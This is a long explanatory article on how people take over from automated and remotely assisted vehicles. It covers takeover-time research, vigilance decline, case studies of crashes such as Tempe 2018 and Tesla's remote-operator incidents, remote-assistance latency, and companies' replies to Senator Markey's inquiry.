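The National Research Council lists manual takeover among the events that can set off an oscillation. Another is disconnecting an autopilot while the aircraft is "out of trim", meaning that the autopilot has been holding the controls against a steady force. When the autopilot disconnects, the pilot suddenly has to resist that force.

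A similar mismatch can occur in a bend, which is one reason for the gradual handover that SAE International allows at Level 4. A car taking a curve with a radius of 500 m at 30 m/s has to accelerate sideways at v²/r, or 1.8 m/s², to stay on the curve. If the software releases the steering and the front wheels straighten, the car drifts 0.9 m towards the outside of the curve in the first second, enough to reach the lane line. If the driver supplies half the necessary steering, the car reaches the line in about 1.4 seconds. A driver who notices the drift and overcorrects may start the weaving that the crossover model describes.

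The accelerator's position can also fail to match what the car is doing. While software controls the speed, the driver's foot is often off the accelerator. If the driver takes over without pressing it, the car starts to slow down, and an electric car may slow sharply. Pressing it too far makes the car surge forward. A remote driver's wheel and pedals may not move with those in the vehicle. The border-patrol drone that crashed near Nogales had a similar mismatch between the levers on its two consoles.

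The overseer may also not know which manoeuvre the software is making. A car that points 2° away from its lane at 30 m/s may be drifting because of a fault or starting an ordinary lane change, which would take about 3.4 seconds at that angle. The two look much alike for the first second. If the overseer waits to find out, a needed correction comes too late, but acting at once may steer the car back towards debris that the software was avoiding.

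### When braking is the wrong default

An overseer who does not understand what is happening may brake, which can cause a crash if the car has to keep moving to stay safe.

Following traffic is the most common example. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart, and the overseer of the front car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 7 m/s². The driver behind responds 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard, but still hits the front car at a relative speed of 10.5 m/s (38 km/h). If the front car had slowed at 2 m/s² instead, the driver behind could have matched its speed after losing about 3 m of the gap. How hard the overseer brakes therefore matters even when there is no obstacle.

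Braking late at a junction can leave a car in the path of crossing traffic. A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs about 16 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². If the overseer's braking takes effect just as the car enters a junction 20 m wide, the car stops inside the junction. If it had continued at the same speed, it would have cleared the junction in less than two seconds.

A railway crossing leaves even less room for error. A train can't steer around a stopped car and may need a kilometre or more to stop. Once a car is on the tracks, the overseer usually has to get it off them, even if they intervened because of a fault that would justify a stop anywhere else.

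Road designers allow drivers more time where stopping is not the right response. AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the design guide of the American state highway departments, allows 14.0 to 14.5 seconds for a driver on an urban road to recognise a complicated situation and complete a change of speed, path or direction. This is a planning figure, and drivers often need much less time. But an overseer who takes over in an emergency may have only a second or two, and braking is often the only response they have time to choose.

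## How well do people in the driver's seat take over?

In experiments, drivers take just under three seconds on average to respond when they have to take over from an automated car. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers about 82 m in that time. Some drivers take much longer, and a driver who responds quickly may still brake too gently or steer towards another vehicle.

### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. Each experiment measured the time from a request to take over, or from the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Most experiments tested several conditions, which gave 520 average times. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The standard deviation measures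 how much the averages differed, so it understates how much individual drivers differ.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or drivers had to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds in situations without urgency.

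Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of a single change.

| Change | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few experiments) | 1.19 s slower |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
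| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one (few experiments) | 1.41 s faster |

Secondary tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no clear effect on takeover time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the alert.

The practice effect suggests that the averages are too favourable. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove under more than one condition, so many of them had just practised a takeover. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. On the other hand, nearly all the experiments used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less need to hurry.

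Figures from real cars are indeed lower. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. But these drivers were testing the cars and their job was to watch the road, so the gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds probably reflects differences between the drivers as well as between the settings.

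An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they are the most likely to crash. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, about one driver in 20 would need 7 seconds or more, and one in 100 would need nearly 10. At 30 m/s, the average driver in that group would travel 108 m before acting, and the slowest one in 20 would travel at least 210 m.

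The type of hazard may matter more than the secondary task. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) had the same drivers face a pedestrian or a crashed vehicle in a simulator while doing nothing else, holding a conversation or performing a memory task. Drivers responded faster and more steadily to the crashed vehicle, while their manoeuvres around the pedestrian took longer and varied more. The secondary tasks had smaller effects on how they controlled the car. The two hazards probably had different effects because a pedestrian may stop, keep walking or turn back, whereas a crashed vehicle stays still.

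Most of these experiments also give drivers a clear warning, whereas a Level 2 driver may get none. The emergency tests in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* allowed 4 or 5 seconds, and *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* describes a 5-second warning. Drivers in *Highly automated driving* had 8 seconds to respond and could read beforehand. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) compares warnings of 4, 6, 8 and 10 seconds. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a study of drivers who had been asleep, the warning lasted 30 seconds, after which the simulated car stopped by itself.

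### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time measures how soon a driver starts to act, but not whether the action is right. Many experiments stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2° or pressed the brake pedal through 10% of its travel. At motorway speed, a steering error not much larger than 2° can soon take a car out of its lane. An experiment could therefore record a quick takeover when the driver is making a dangerous steering error.

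Short takeover times also tend to come from dangerous situations, because drivers hurry when they have to. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time responded fast but braked or steered violently. They argue that designers should focus on giving drivers enough time, for example with longer-range sensors, and not necessarily on lowering the average takeover time. Liang and colleagues add that too much time can also do harm, because a driver who gets a takeover request long before any problem is visible may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

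*Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reaction time can miss important differences. Wang and colleagues put 32 people in a simulated Level 3 car. In some trials participants had one assigned non-driving task, and in others they could choose among several and switch freely. The link between drivers' absorption in these tasks and their risk of collision differed between the two kinds of trial, but the link between absorption and reaction time did not detectably differ. The study tested many relationships, so any single finding could be due to chance.

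*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides the best evidence from real roads. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers, most of them in cars with factory-fitted driver assistance. Each recording covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over.

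Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

Time to collision can keep falling during a takeover because braking takes time to work. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed. Then

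rate of change of time to collision = −1 + sb/c²

The time to collision rises only when b is greater than c²/s. Suppose the gap s is 30 m and the closing speed c is 10 m/s, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. For that time to rise at once, the driver has to reduce the closing speed at a rate b of more than 3.3 m/s². If the driver manages only 2 m/s², the time to collision falls to about 2.2 seconds before it recovers, and the cars end up 5 m apart.

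The driver in this example avoids a crash, so a falling time to collision does not prove that a takeover has failed. The recordings can't show what the assistance would have done if the driver had left it on. But many drivers in the recordings take over while the danger is still growing, which leaves little room for a weak or mistaken first response. Wang and Zhou estimate that the conflict ended within five seconds in about three-quarters of the cases.

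They also reviewed 749 takeovers that their screening had flagged as safety-critical. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. Of those 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover in 40%, and the driver braked harder than 5 m/s² in 17%.

### What long monitoring does to attention

People get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call the ability to keep noticing such events vigilance. Norman Mackworth (1948) asked people to watch a pointer like a clock hand for two hours and report when it made an unusually long jump. Their accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15% after the first half-hour. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a similar decline in people monitoring an automated car, who detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly as a 40-minute simulated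 drive went on.

Drivers who stop watching also lose situational awareness, their knowledge of what is around the car, what it means and what is likely to happen next. They can put their hands back on the wheel before they have regained that awareness. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which the time drivers needed to get their hands and feet ready barely changed from one scenario to another, while the time they needed to work out what to do varied.

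Wang and colleagues measured this loss of awareness with eye-tracking glasses. When participants had one assigned task, they looked at traffic a median of once in the 20 seconds before the request to take over. When they could choose their tasks, the median was zero. They also rated their trust in the car higher (78 out of 100, compared with 71) and their readiness to take over lower (52, compared with 62).

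### Tempe, 2018: a missed intervention

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s before impact | Radar detects Herzberg while the car is travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) |
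| 5.2 to 1.5 s before | The software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and does not predict her path correctly |
| 1.2 s before | The software recognises the danger but holds back any braking for one second |
| 0.2 s before | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 s before | The safety driver takes hold of the steering wheel, which switches the automation off |
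| 0.7 s after | The safety driver brakes |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard at false alarms. Uber relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies, but the software alerted her too late for anyone to respond. She had been looking down until about a second before the impact.

An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 57 m to stop, so one who began to respond three seconds before the impact would have stopped just in time. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It identified the probable cause as the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her mobile phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for overseeing its safety drivers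 poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that automation can produce. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one.

### Mountain View, 2018: a takeover that caused a crash

Seven months later, a Waymo safety driver in Mountain View, California, was watching the road and took over promptly. According to *The Very Human Challenge of Safe Driving* (2018), a post by Waymo's then chief executive John Krafcik, a car on the left began to move into the Waymo vehicle's lane on 19 October. The safety driver took control, moved right to avoid it, and collided with a motorcyclist coming up from behind on that side. The motorcyclist was injured.

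Krafcik wrote that Waymo's software had been tracking the motorcycle while the safety driver concentrated on the car. In Waymo's simulation, the software slowed the Waymo vehicle and shifted it slightly within its lane, which avoided a collision. No outside investigator appears to have confirmed this result, and Waymo had an interest in showing that its software was not to blame.

The driver clearly steered the wrong way, whether or not the simulation is right. If it is right, the takeover was also unnecessary. The driver saw the danger on the left and reacted in time, but did not check whether the space on the right was free. Driving manually until then might have made the driver more aware of the motorcycle, although ordinary motorists make the same mistake.

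### Anhui, 2025: a few seconds to act

The driver of a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car with Level 2 assistance, had no such job or training. On the night of 29 March 2025, the car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, China, and three people died. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead and diverted traffic to the other carriageway.

The known timeline comes from a statement Xiaomi published on 1 April 2025, based on data from the car. The driver had switched the assistance on at 22:27 and was travelling at 116 km/h. At 22:36 the car warned the driver to hold the steering wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down. One second later, the driver took over, turned the wheel about 22° to the left and pressed the brake pedal to 31% of its travel. At 22:44:26 the wheel was turned about 1° to the right and the pedal was at 38%. The collision happened between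 22:44:26 and 22:44:28. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the collision was about 97 km/h.

The car therefore hit the barrier roughly two to four seconds after the warning. These times could be off by up to a second because the statement rounds them to whole seconds. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 m in two seconds and 129 m in four. Braking at 7 m/s², it needs about 74 m to stop if the brakes work immediately, and about 106 m if the driver takes one second to respond.

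By Xiaomi's account, this driver responded faster than the average participant in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined. The driver may have braked too gently, although pedal position does not directly measure braking force. But if the collision came early in the two-to-four-second window, even perfect braking could only have reduced the impact. In that case, the driver could have avoided the collision only by noticing the roadworks before the car detected them. Level 2 requires drivers to notice such hazards themselves, but long periods of monitoring make them less likely to do so.

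### How many crashes have safety drivers prevented?

The Tempe and Mountain View crashes are on record because somebody was hurt, but when a safety driver takes over and no crash follows, there is no crash record. Defenders of road testing can therefore argue that the famous failures are misleading, since trained safety drivers may have prevented many more crashes than they missed or caused.

Waymo tried to count the crashes its safety drivers prevented over 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*). For every disengagement, meaning every time a car left automated mode, the researchers simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had left the automation on.

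The simulation started from the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement. Waymo's engineers fed the recorded sensor data into the software version the car had been running, and computed where the car would have driven over the next few seconds. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped at any moment with the recorded position of another road user.

An overlap in the simulation did not always mean there would have been a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian who is not going to cross. The safety driver takes over and keeps the speed up, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, where no one takes over, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded car behind drives through it. In such cases, the engineers replaced the recorded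 movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve after a typical response time. If the vehicles still touched, the engineers estimated the severity from the speed and angle of the impact.

In 27 cases where no contact occurred, the simulation predicted that there would have been one without the disengagement. In two others, contact did occur, but the simulation predicted a moderately worse one without the disengagement. Schwall and colleagues therefore report 29 simulated contacts, alongside 18 actual ones. One of the actual contacts happened during a further 65,000 miles driven without a safety driver.

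On these figures, Waymo's cars would have had 46 contacts in the miles with safety drivers if nobody had intervened. They actually had 19, so the safety drivers prevented more than half. Many of the contacts were trivial, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In the eight most severe, an airbag inflated or would have inflated, and five of those eight were simulated outcomes. In one of these five, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo vehicle's lane at night. In the simulation, the Waymo vehicle braked to a stop and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

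In four of the simulated crashes, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. The safety driver noticed the passing car and disengaged the automation, but in simulation the software turned across the other car's path. The roles were reversed in Mountain View, where, by Waymo's account, the software had detected a vehicle on the right that the safety driver missed.

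Waymo produced these figures using its own models, and they can be too high or too low. The model of other road users gave a single response to each situation, so it could not represent the full range of attentive and distracted drivers. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated crashes might not have happened in reality and that some disengagements they counted as harmless might have prevented real crashes. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor road driving is enough on its own to judge whether a car is ready. Schwall and colleagues' analysis covers software from 2019 on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and 6.1 million miles is too few to estimate how often severe crashes happen.

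Still, the model would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result, so the defenders' reply is probably right about this kind of testing. It is a much weaker defence of asking ordinary motorists to do the same job. Waymo selected people with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn that these safety drivers' performance does not predict the general public's. The Tempe crash shows that even a paid safety driver can fail when the employer does not check that the driver is watching.

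Better software also makes the safety driver's job harder. Waymo's safety drivers prevented one predicted contact about every 226,000 miles. At 200 miles per shift, a driver would face such a situation about once in 1,100 shifts, or more than four years of full-time work. The driver would have to stay alert through all the other shifts, with few chances to practise preventing a contact.

### How many takeovers are needed?

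Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9% of disengagements. Takeovers that prevent a crash are therefore a tiny minority, even among trained safety drivers. The rest were not necessarily mistakes, because the study's definition of disengagement includes routine switches to manual driving, and a takeover can be reasonable even if no crash would have followed.

More recent studies find that ordinary drivers often take over for reasons other than danger. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier road study in which drivers labelled their reasons for intervening while a system controlled the car's speed. Most interventions were voluntary adjustments unrelated to any traffic problem, such as taking a bend faster or slowing down later for a new speed limit.

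In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied takeovers from supervised automated cars in three Chinese cities as training data for a policy. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems in their raw logs, lane changes 33.5% and obstacle avoidance 22.3%. These categories do not separate needed takeovers from unneeded ones, because a missed turn may be only an inconvenience while a bad lane change can be dangerous. Ren and colleagues note that drivers may intervene too late or when the software's plan was reasonable.

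Wang and Zhou modeled how people brake behind another vehicle and compared the model with what the driver assistance did just before a takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted for a human driver. Adding this measure improved their predictions of takeovers only slightly, and driving differently from a person is not necessarily unsafe.

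## Can a person outside the vehicle intervene precisely enough?

A person outside the vehicle can often help a stationary car safely, because the car can wait while they look and think. They can do much less for a car in fast traffic. Camera images take time to reach them and their reply takes time to travel back, so the danger may be over before it arrives. Remote staff also make mistakes when there is no hurry. They have steered slow cars into fixed objects, and one answered a yes-or-no question wrongly.

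Much of the public information about this work comes from an investigation by US Senator Edward Markey. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Nearly all the companies said their remote staff only advise the vehicles, but Tesla said its staff sometimes drive them.

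### How remote driving and remote assistance work

In remote driving, the car sends live images over a data link to a person, who sends back steering and pedal commands. The person sees the effect of these commands only when new images arrive, and then adjusts them. This loop runs until the person hands control back.

In remote assistance, the software usually starts the exchange when it meets something it cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure. The person looks at the scene and sends back an answer, an approval or a suggested path. The software then decides how to use the advice.

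| | Remote driving | Remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | Live images, late by the one-way latency | Images of the scene, late by the same amount |
| What the person sends back | A stream of steering, accelerator and brake commands | An answer, an approval or a suggested path |
| Who carries it out | The car's motors and brakes, following the person's commands | The software, which may be able to reject or change the advice |
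| What happens if the link fails | The car has lost its driver and must stop by itself | The software goes on driving or seeks a minimal risk condition |

The companies differ in how much they let an assistant influence the vehicle. May Mobility says in its reply to Markey that its assistants can approve manoeuvres outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. The software must validate each suggestion, and can reject, adjust or delay it if conditions on the road have changed. Waymo's assistants do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, according to The Verge.

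Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a request for help from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Several other companies told Markey that their vehicles also try to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot contact an assistant in time. His office objects that this assumes a vehicle can find a safe place to stop without the help it has just requested. The objection is strongest where the vehicle is stuck in a live lane or on a railway crossing.

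Remote assistants do not usually watch a car before it needs them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. They respond to requests and do not monitor any vehicle continuously, which spares them the long, uneventful watching that dulls a Level 2 driver's attention. But they begin each request without having seen what led up to it.

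People outside the vehicle cannot act as emergency drivers either. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped vehicles in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) hit her. Waymo said the car had braked to below 6 mph before contact (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes about 0.7 seconds at 7 m/s². A remote driver who needed 1.5 seconds to respond would not yet have braked, even over a link with no delay.

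NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, records that a remote assistant in Michigan became involved after the car collided with a student. The assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The girl reported minor injuries.

### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Companies that run automated vehicles must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Tesla withheld the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes until May 2026, when it released 17. Two of these described crashes under remote control, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026). *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek) describes a third, and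 *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (UA.News) adds two from August 2026.

| Date and place | Speed | Object struck | What the remote driver was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | 8 mph (13 km/h) | Metal fence | Moving a car that had stopped at the side of a street; turned left across the street and mounted the kerb |
| January 2026, Austin | 9 mph (14 km/h) | Temporary construction barricade | Driving straight on after a request for help with navigation |
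| May 2026, Houston | 2 mph (3 km/h) | Tree stump | Getting a car out of a dead-end road, by way of a grassy slope |
| August 2026, Dallas | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | Parked SUV | Moving forward between the SUV and a concrete mixer |
| August 2026, Austin | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | Rubbish container | Passing through an alley between the container and a utility pole |

The details of the first two come from Tesla's descriptions in the NHTSA data, reproduced in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026). In both cases, a "safety monitor", a Tesla employee riding in the car, had asked for remote help. No passengers were on board.

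Only some accounts of the first crash report an injury. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* reports that the safety monitor had "minor" injuries and did not go to hospital. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, which lists crashes from the NHTSA data, also gives a minor injury for a July 2025 collision with a fixed object. Tesla's written description of the fence crash mentions no injury, and neither does the summary in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

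A different crash that month may have added to the confusion. An SUV rear-ended a Tesla moving forward at 2 mph, and the safety monitor reported minor pain and sought a medical evaluation. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla later updated the record of a 2 mph crash with an SUV to show that someone had been in hospital.

WIRED's account of the fence crash is probably right. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, an analyst's reading of the NHTSA data, Motorhead (2026) counts two injury crashes with safety monitors on board, one of which led to a hospital stay. That matches a minor injury at the fence and a more serious one in the SUV crash.

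The sources also disagree about where the safety monitors sat. WIRED places them in the passenger seat, while O'Kane places them behind the wheel. A monitor behind the wheel could have braked when the remote driver headed for the fence, but one in the passenger seat would have had no brake pedal within reach.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these five crashes, because Tesla has not disclosed how many times its remote drivers have taken over. Five crashes would mean that one takeover in ten failed if there were 50 takeovers, or one in 10,000 if there were 50,000. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out interventions that did not end in a crash.

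The count of five may also be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* states that the reports can contain incomplete or unverified information. Motorhead notes that in two of the five, Tesla did not enter a remote operator in the driver-type field, so the operator is mentioned only in the written description.

The reports are more useful for showing what kind of mistake remote drivers make. In all five cases the car was moving slowly and the object was stationary, so no sudden hazard forced the driver to react quickly. The drivers seem to have misjudged where the car was going, how much room it had or what lay in its path. Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the first two crashes raise questions about how much of the surroundings remote drivers can see, how sharp the images are and how late they arrive. Someone at the wheel might also have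 missed the hidden stump in Houston, but would probably have had a better view of a fence, a barricade or a parked SUV.

### How much delay can a remote driver tolerate?

Markey asked each company for its average and worst-case latency. His report gives these figures:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | Not reported |
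| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | Not reported |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not reported |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to assistant, 80 ms back | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The typical figures are a poor guide to the slowest connections. Waymo reports medians, so half of its delays are longer. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual latency. The report does not specify whether the worst-case figures are one-way, though it discusses them alongside the one-way averages.

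Most of these companies use the link only for advice. Tesla lets remote staff drive, so the latency of its link matters most, but Tesla gave no figure.

Markey's office cites an experiment by Neumeier and colleagues (2019), *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving?*, as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office compares this threshold with the companies' one-way latencies but does not say whether the threshold is one-way or round-trip. Only Motional's link from vehicle to assistant has a typical one-way latency that high. If the threshold is round-trip, Nuro's link, Motional's and both of Waymo's reach or exceed it, assuming that Nuro's and Waymo's delays are the same in both directions.

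Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much latency makes remote assistance dangerous, so neither reading shows that the companies' advice arrives too late to be safe. If a car is stopped and will wait for an answer, another half-second may make no difference. It could matter if the scene changes in that time, such as a pedestrian stepping out, and the software acts on the old answer without checking.

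The crossover model, which treats driver and car as one feedback loop, shows why steering is more demanding. As an illustration only, suppose someone had to keep a car in its lane over a link like Waymo's. If latency were the same in both directions, the round trip would take about 0.3 seconds from a US centre and 0.5 seconds from an overseas one. McRuer and Krendel's trained operators had their own delay of 0.33 seconds, so the total delay τ would be 0.63 or 0.83 seconds.

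The phase margin must not fall below zero, which limits how forcefully the driver can correct:

highest ω without growing swings = π/(2τ)

This gives about 2.5 radians per second for the US link and 1.9 for the overseas link. The trained operators corrected at 3.25 radians per second, so the car would weave more and more widely over either link unless they corrected more gently. To keep the safety margin they had without a data link, they would need to reduce ω to about 1.7 for the US link or 1.3 for the overseas link, and the car would then wander roughly 1.9 or 2.5 times as far from its line.

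Delay is most harmful when the car has to keep moving. This calculation does not describe Waymo's service, because Waymo's assistants do not steer. It also does not describe the Tesla crashes well, because a remote driver creeping out of an alley can move a little, stop and look again.

Latency also lengthens a car's stopping distance. With a round-trip latency of 0.5 seconds, a car moving at 30 m/s would travel an extra 15 m before it began to brake. At 9 mph, the speed of the barricade crash, it would travel an extra 2 m, which could be enough to cause a collision. At 0.4 mph, the extra distance would be only 9 cm. That could still matter in a very tight gap, but a remote driver moving so slowly has plenty of time to stop before the gap closes. Delay alone is therefore a poor explanation for the two crashes in August.

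### What the speed limits achieve

In a letter to Markey dated 26 March 2026, Tesla's policy director, Karen Steakley, called remote driving "the final escalation maneuver" after staff have tried everything else. Futurism quotes her explanation that its purpose is to move a car promptly out of a bad position. According to eWeek's *Not So Autonomous*, a remote driver can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or slower, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h).

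The starting limit prevents the most dangerous kind of handover, in which a remote person suddenly has to steer a fast car. The upper limit reduces the damage when the remote driver makes a mistake. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* describes its own remote-driving system as safe below 20 km/h, which is slightly above Tesla's upper limit. That result is for a different vehicle and link, so it does not establish that Tesla's limit is safe.

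All five crashes happened within Tesla's speed limit. One car, travelling at 8 mph, climbed a kerb, hit a fence and apparently hurt someone on board. It could have injured a pedestrian in its path more seriously.

Waymo has a slower and more restricted tool, which lets a specially trained employee in the United States prompt a stuck car to move forward out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in its February 2026 letter to Markey, which Electrek quotes, that the function "has never been used outside of training". Only the Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

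A car at 2 mph has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 10 mph, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. Fixed steering angles also leave the employee fewer ways to steer wrongly, but the employee can still misjudge whether the way ahead is clear. Tesla's car in Houston was moving at 2 mph when it hit the stump, and a car that slow can still trap someone or stop in a worse place. Waymo has used the tool only in training, so there is no evidence from public roads of how well it works.

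### The wrong answer in Austin

A remote assistant advises the car instead of steering it over a delayed connection, but the advice can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong advice. The morning was clear and dry, and the street has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between them.

In the NTSB's account, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo software sent remote assistance a query about whether the bus had active signals, and a fourth car drove past before the assistant replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and another car followed it.

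The NTSB published this account on 3 March 2026 and still labelled it preliminary in September, with the wrong answer unexplained.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. This seems unlikely at Waymo's typical latency for US centres, because the bus was standing still and its signals stayed on. A fault in the connection or a poor view of the signals could still have misled the assistant. The assistant might also have inferred from cars driving past the bus that its signals were off, but nothing in the NTSB account shows this.

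Shepardson reports that before Waymo's recall in December 2025, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo said that a software issue had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. On 12 January, the assistant could have prevented the same mistake when asked, but gave an answer that allowed it.

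### Can the software reject bad advice?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", even if the assistant had worked from outdated images or sound. Waymo wrote that its software can reject a suggestion. Interiano gives a similar assurance about Aurora's trucks.

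This protection depends on what the assistant is asked. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked van, the software can check the path against its own sensor data and reject it. When the software's own reading is uncertain and it requests a fact from the assistant, it has much less to check the answer against. In Austin, the assistant was asked whether the signals were active. If the software's reading had been certain enough to overrule a wrong "No", it would hardly have needed the assistant's answer. The companies' assurance may therefore hold for many bad suggestions but fail for the questions where the vehicle relies most on a human.

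Outsiders cannot tell how often either happens, because none of the seven companies disclosed how frequently its assistants intervene. Tesla replied that the figure would reveal trade secrets. May Mobility argued that its rate changes quickly as the technology improves, and that companies measure it too differently for a fair comparison. Missy Cummings, a professor of engineering at George Mason University, gave a different explanation in remarks quoted by Futurism, saying that the figures would show how far the vehicles are from real autonomy.

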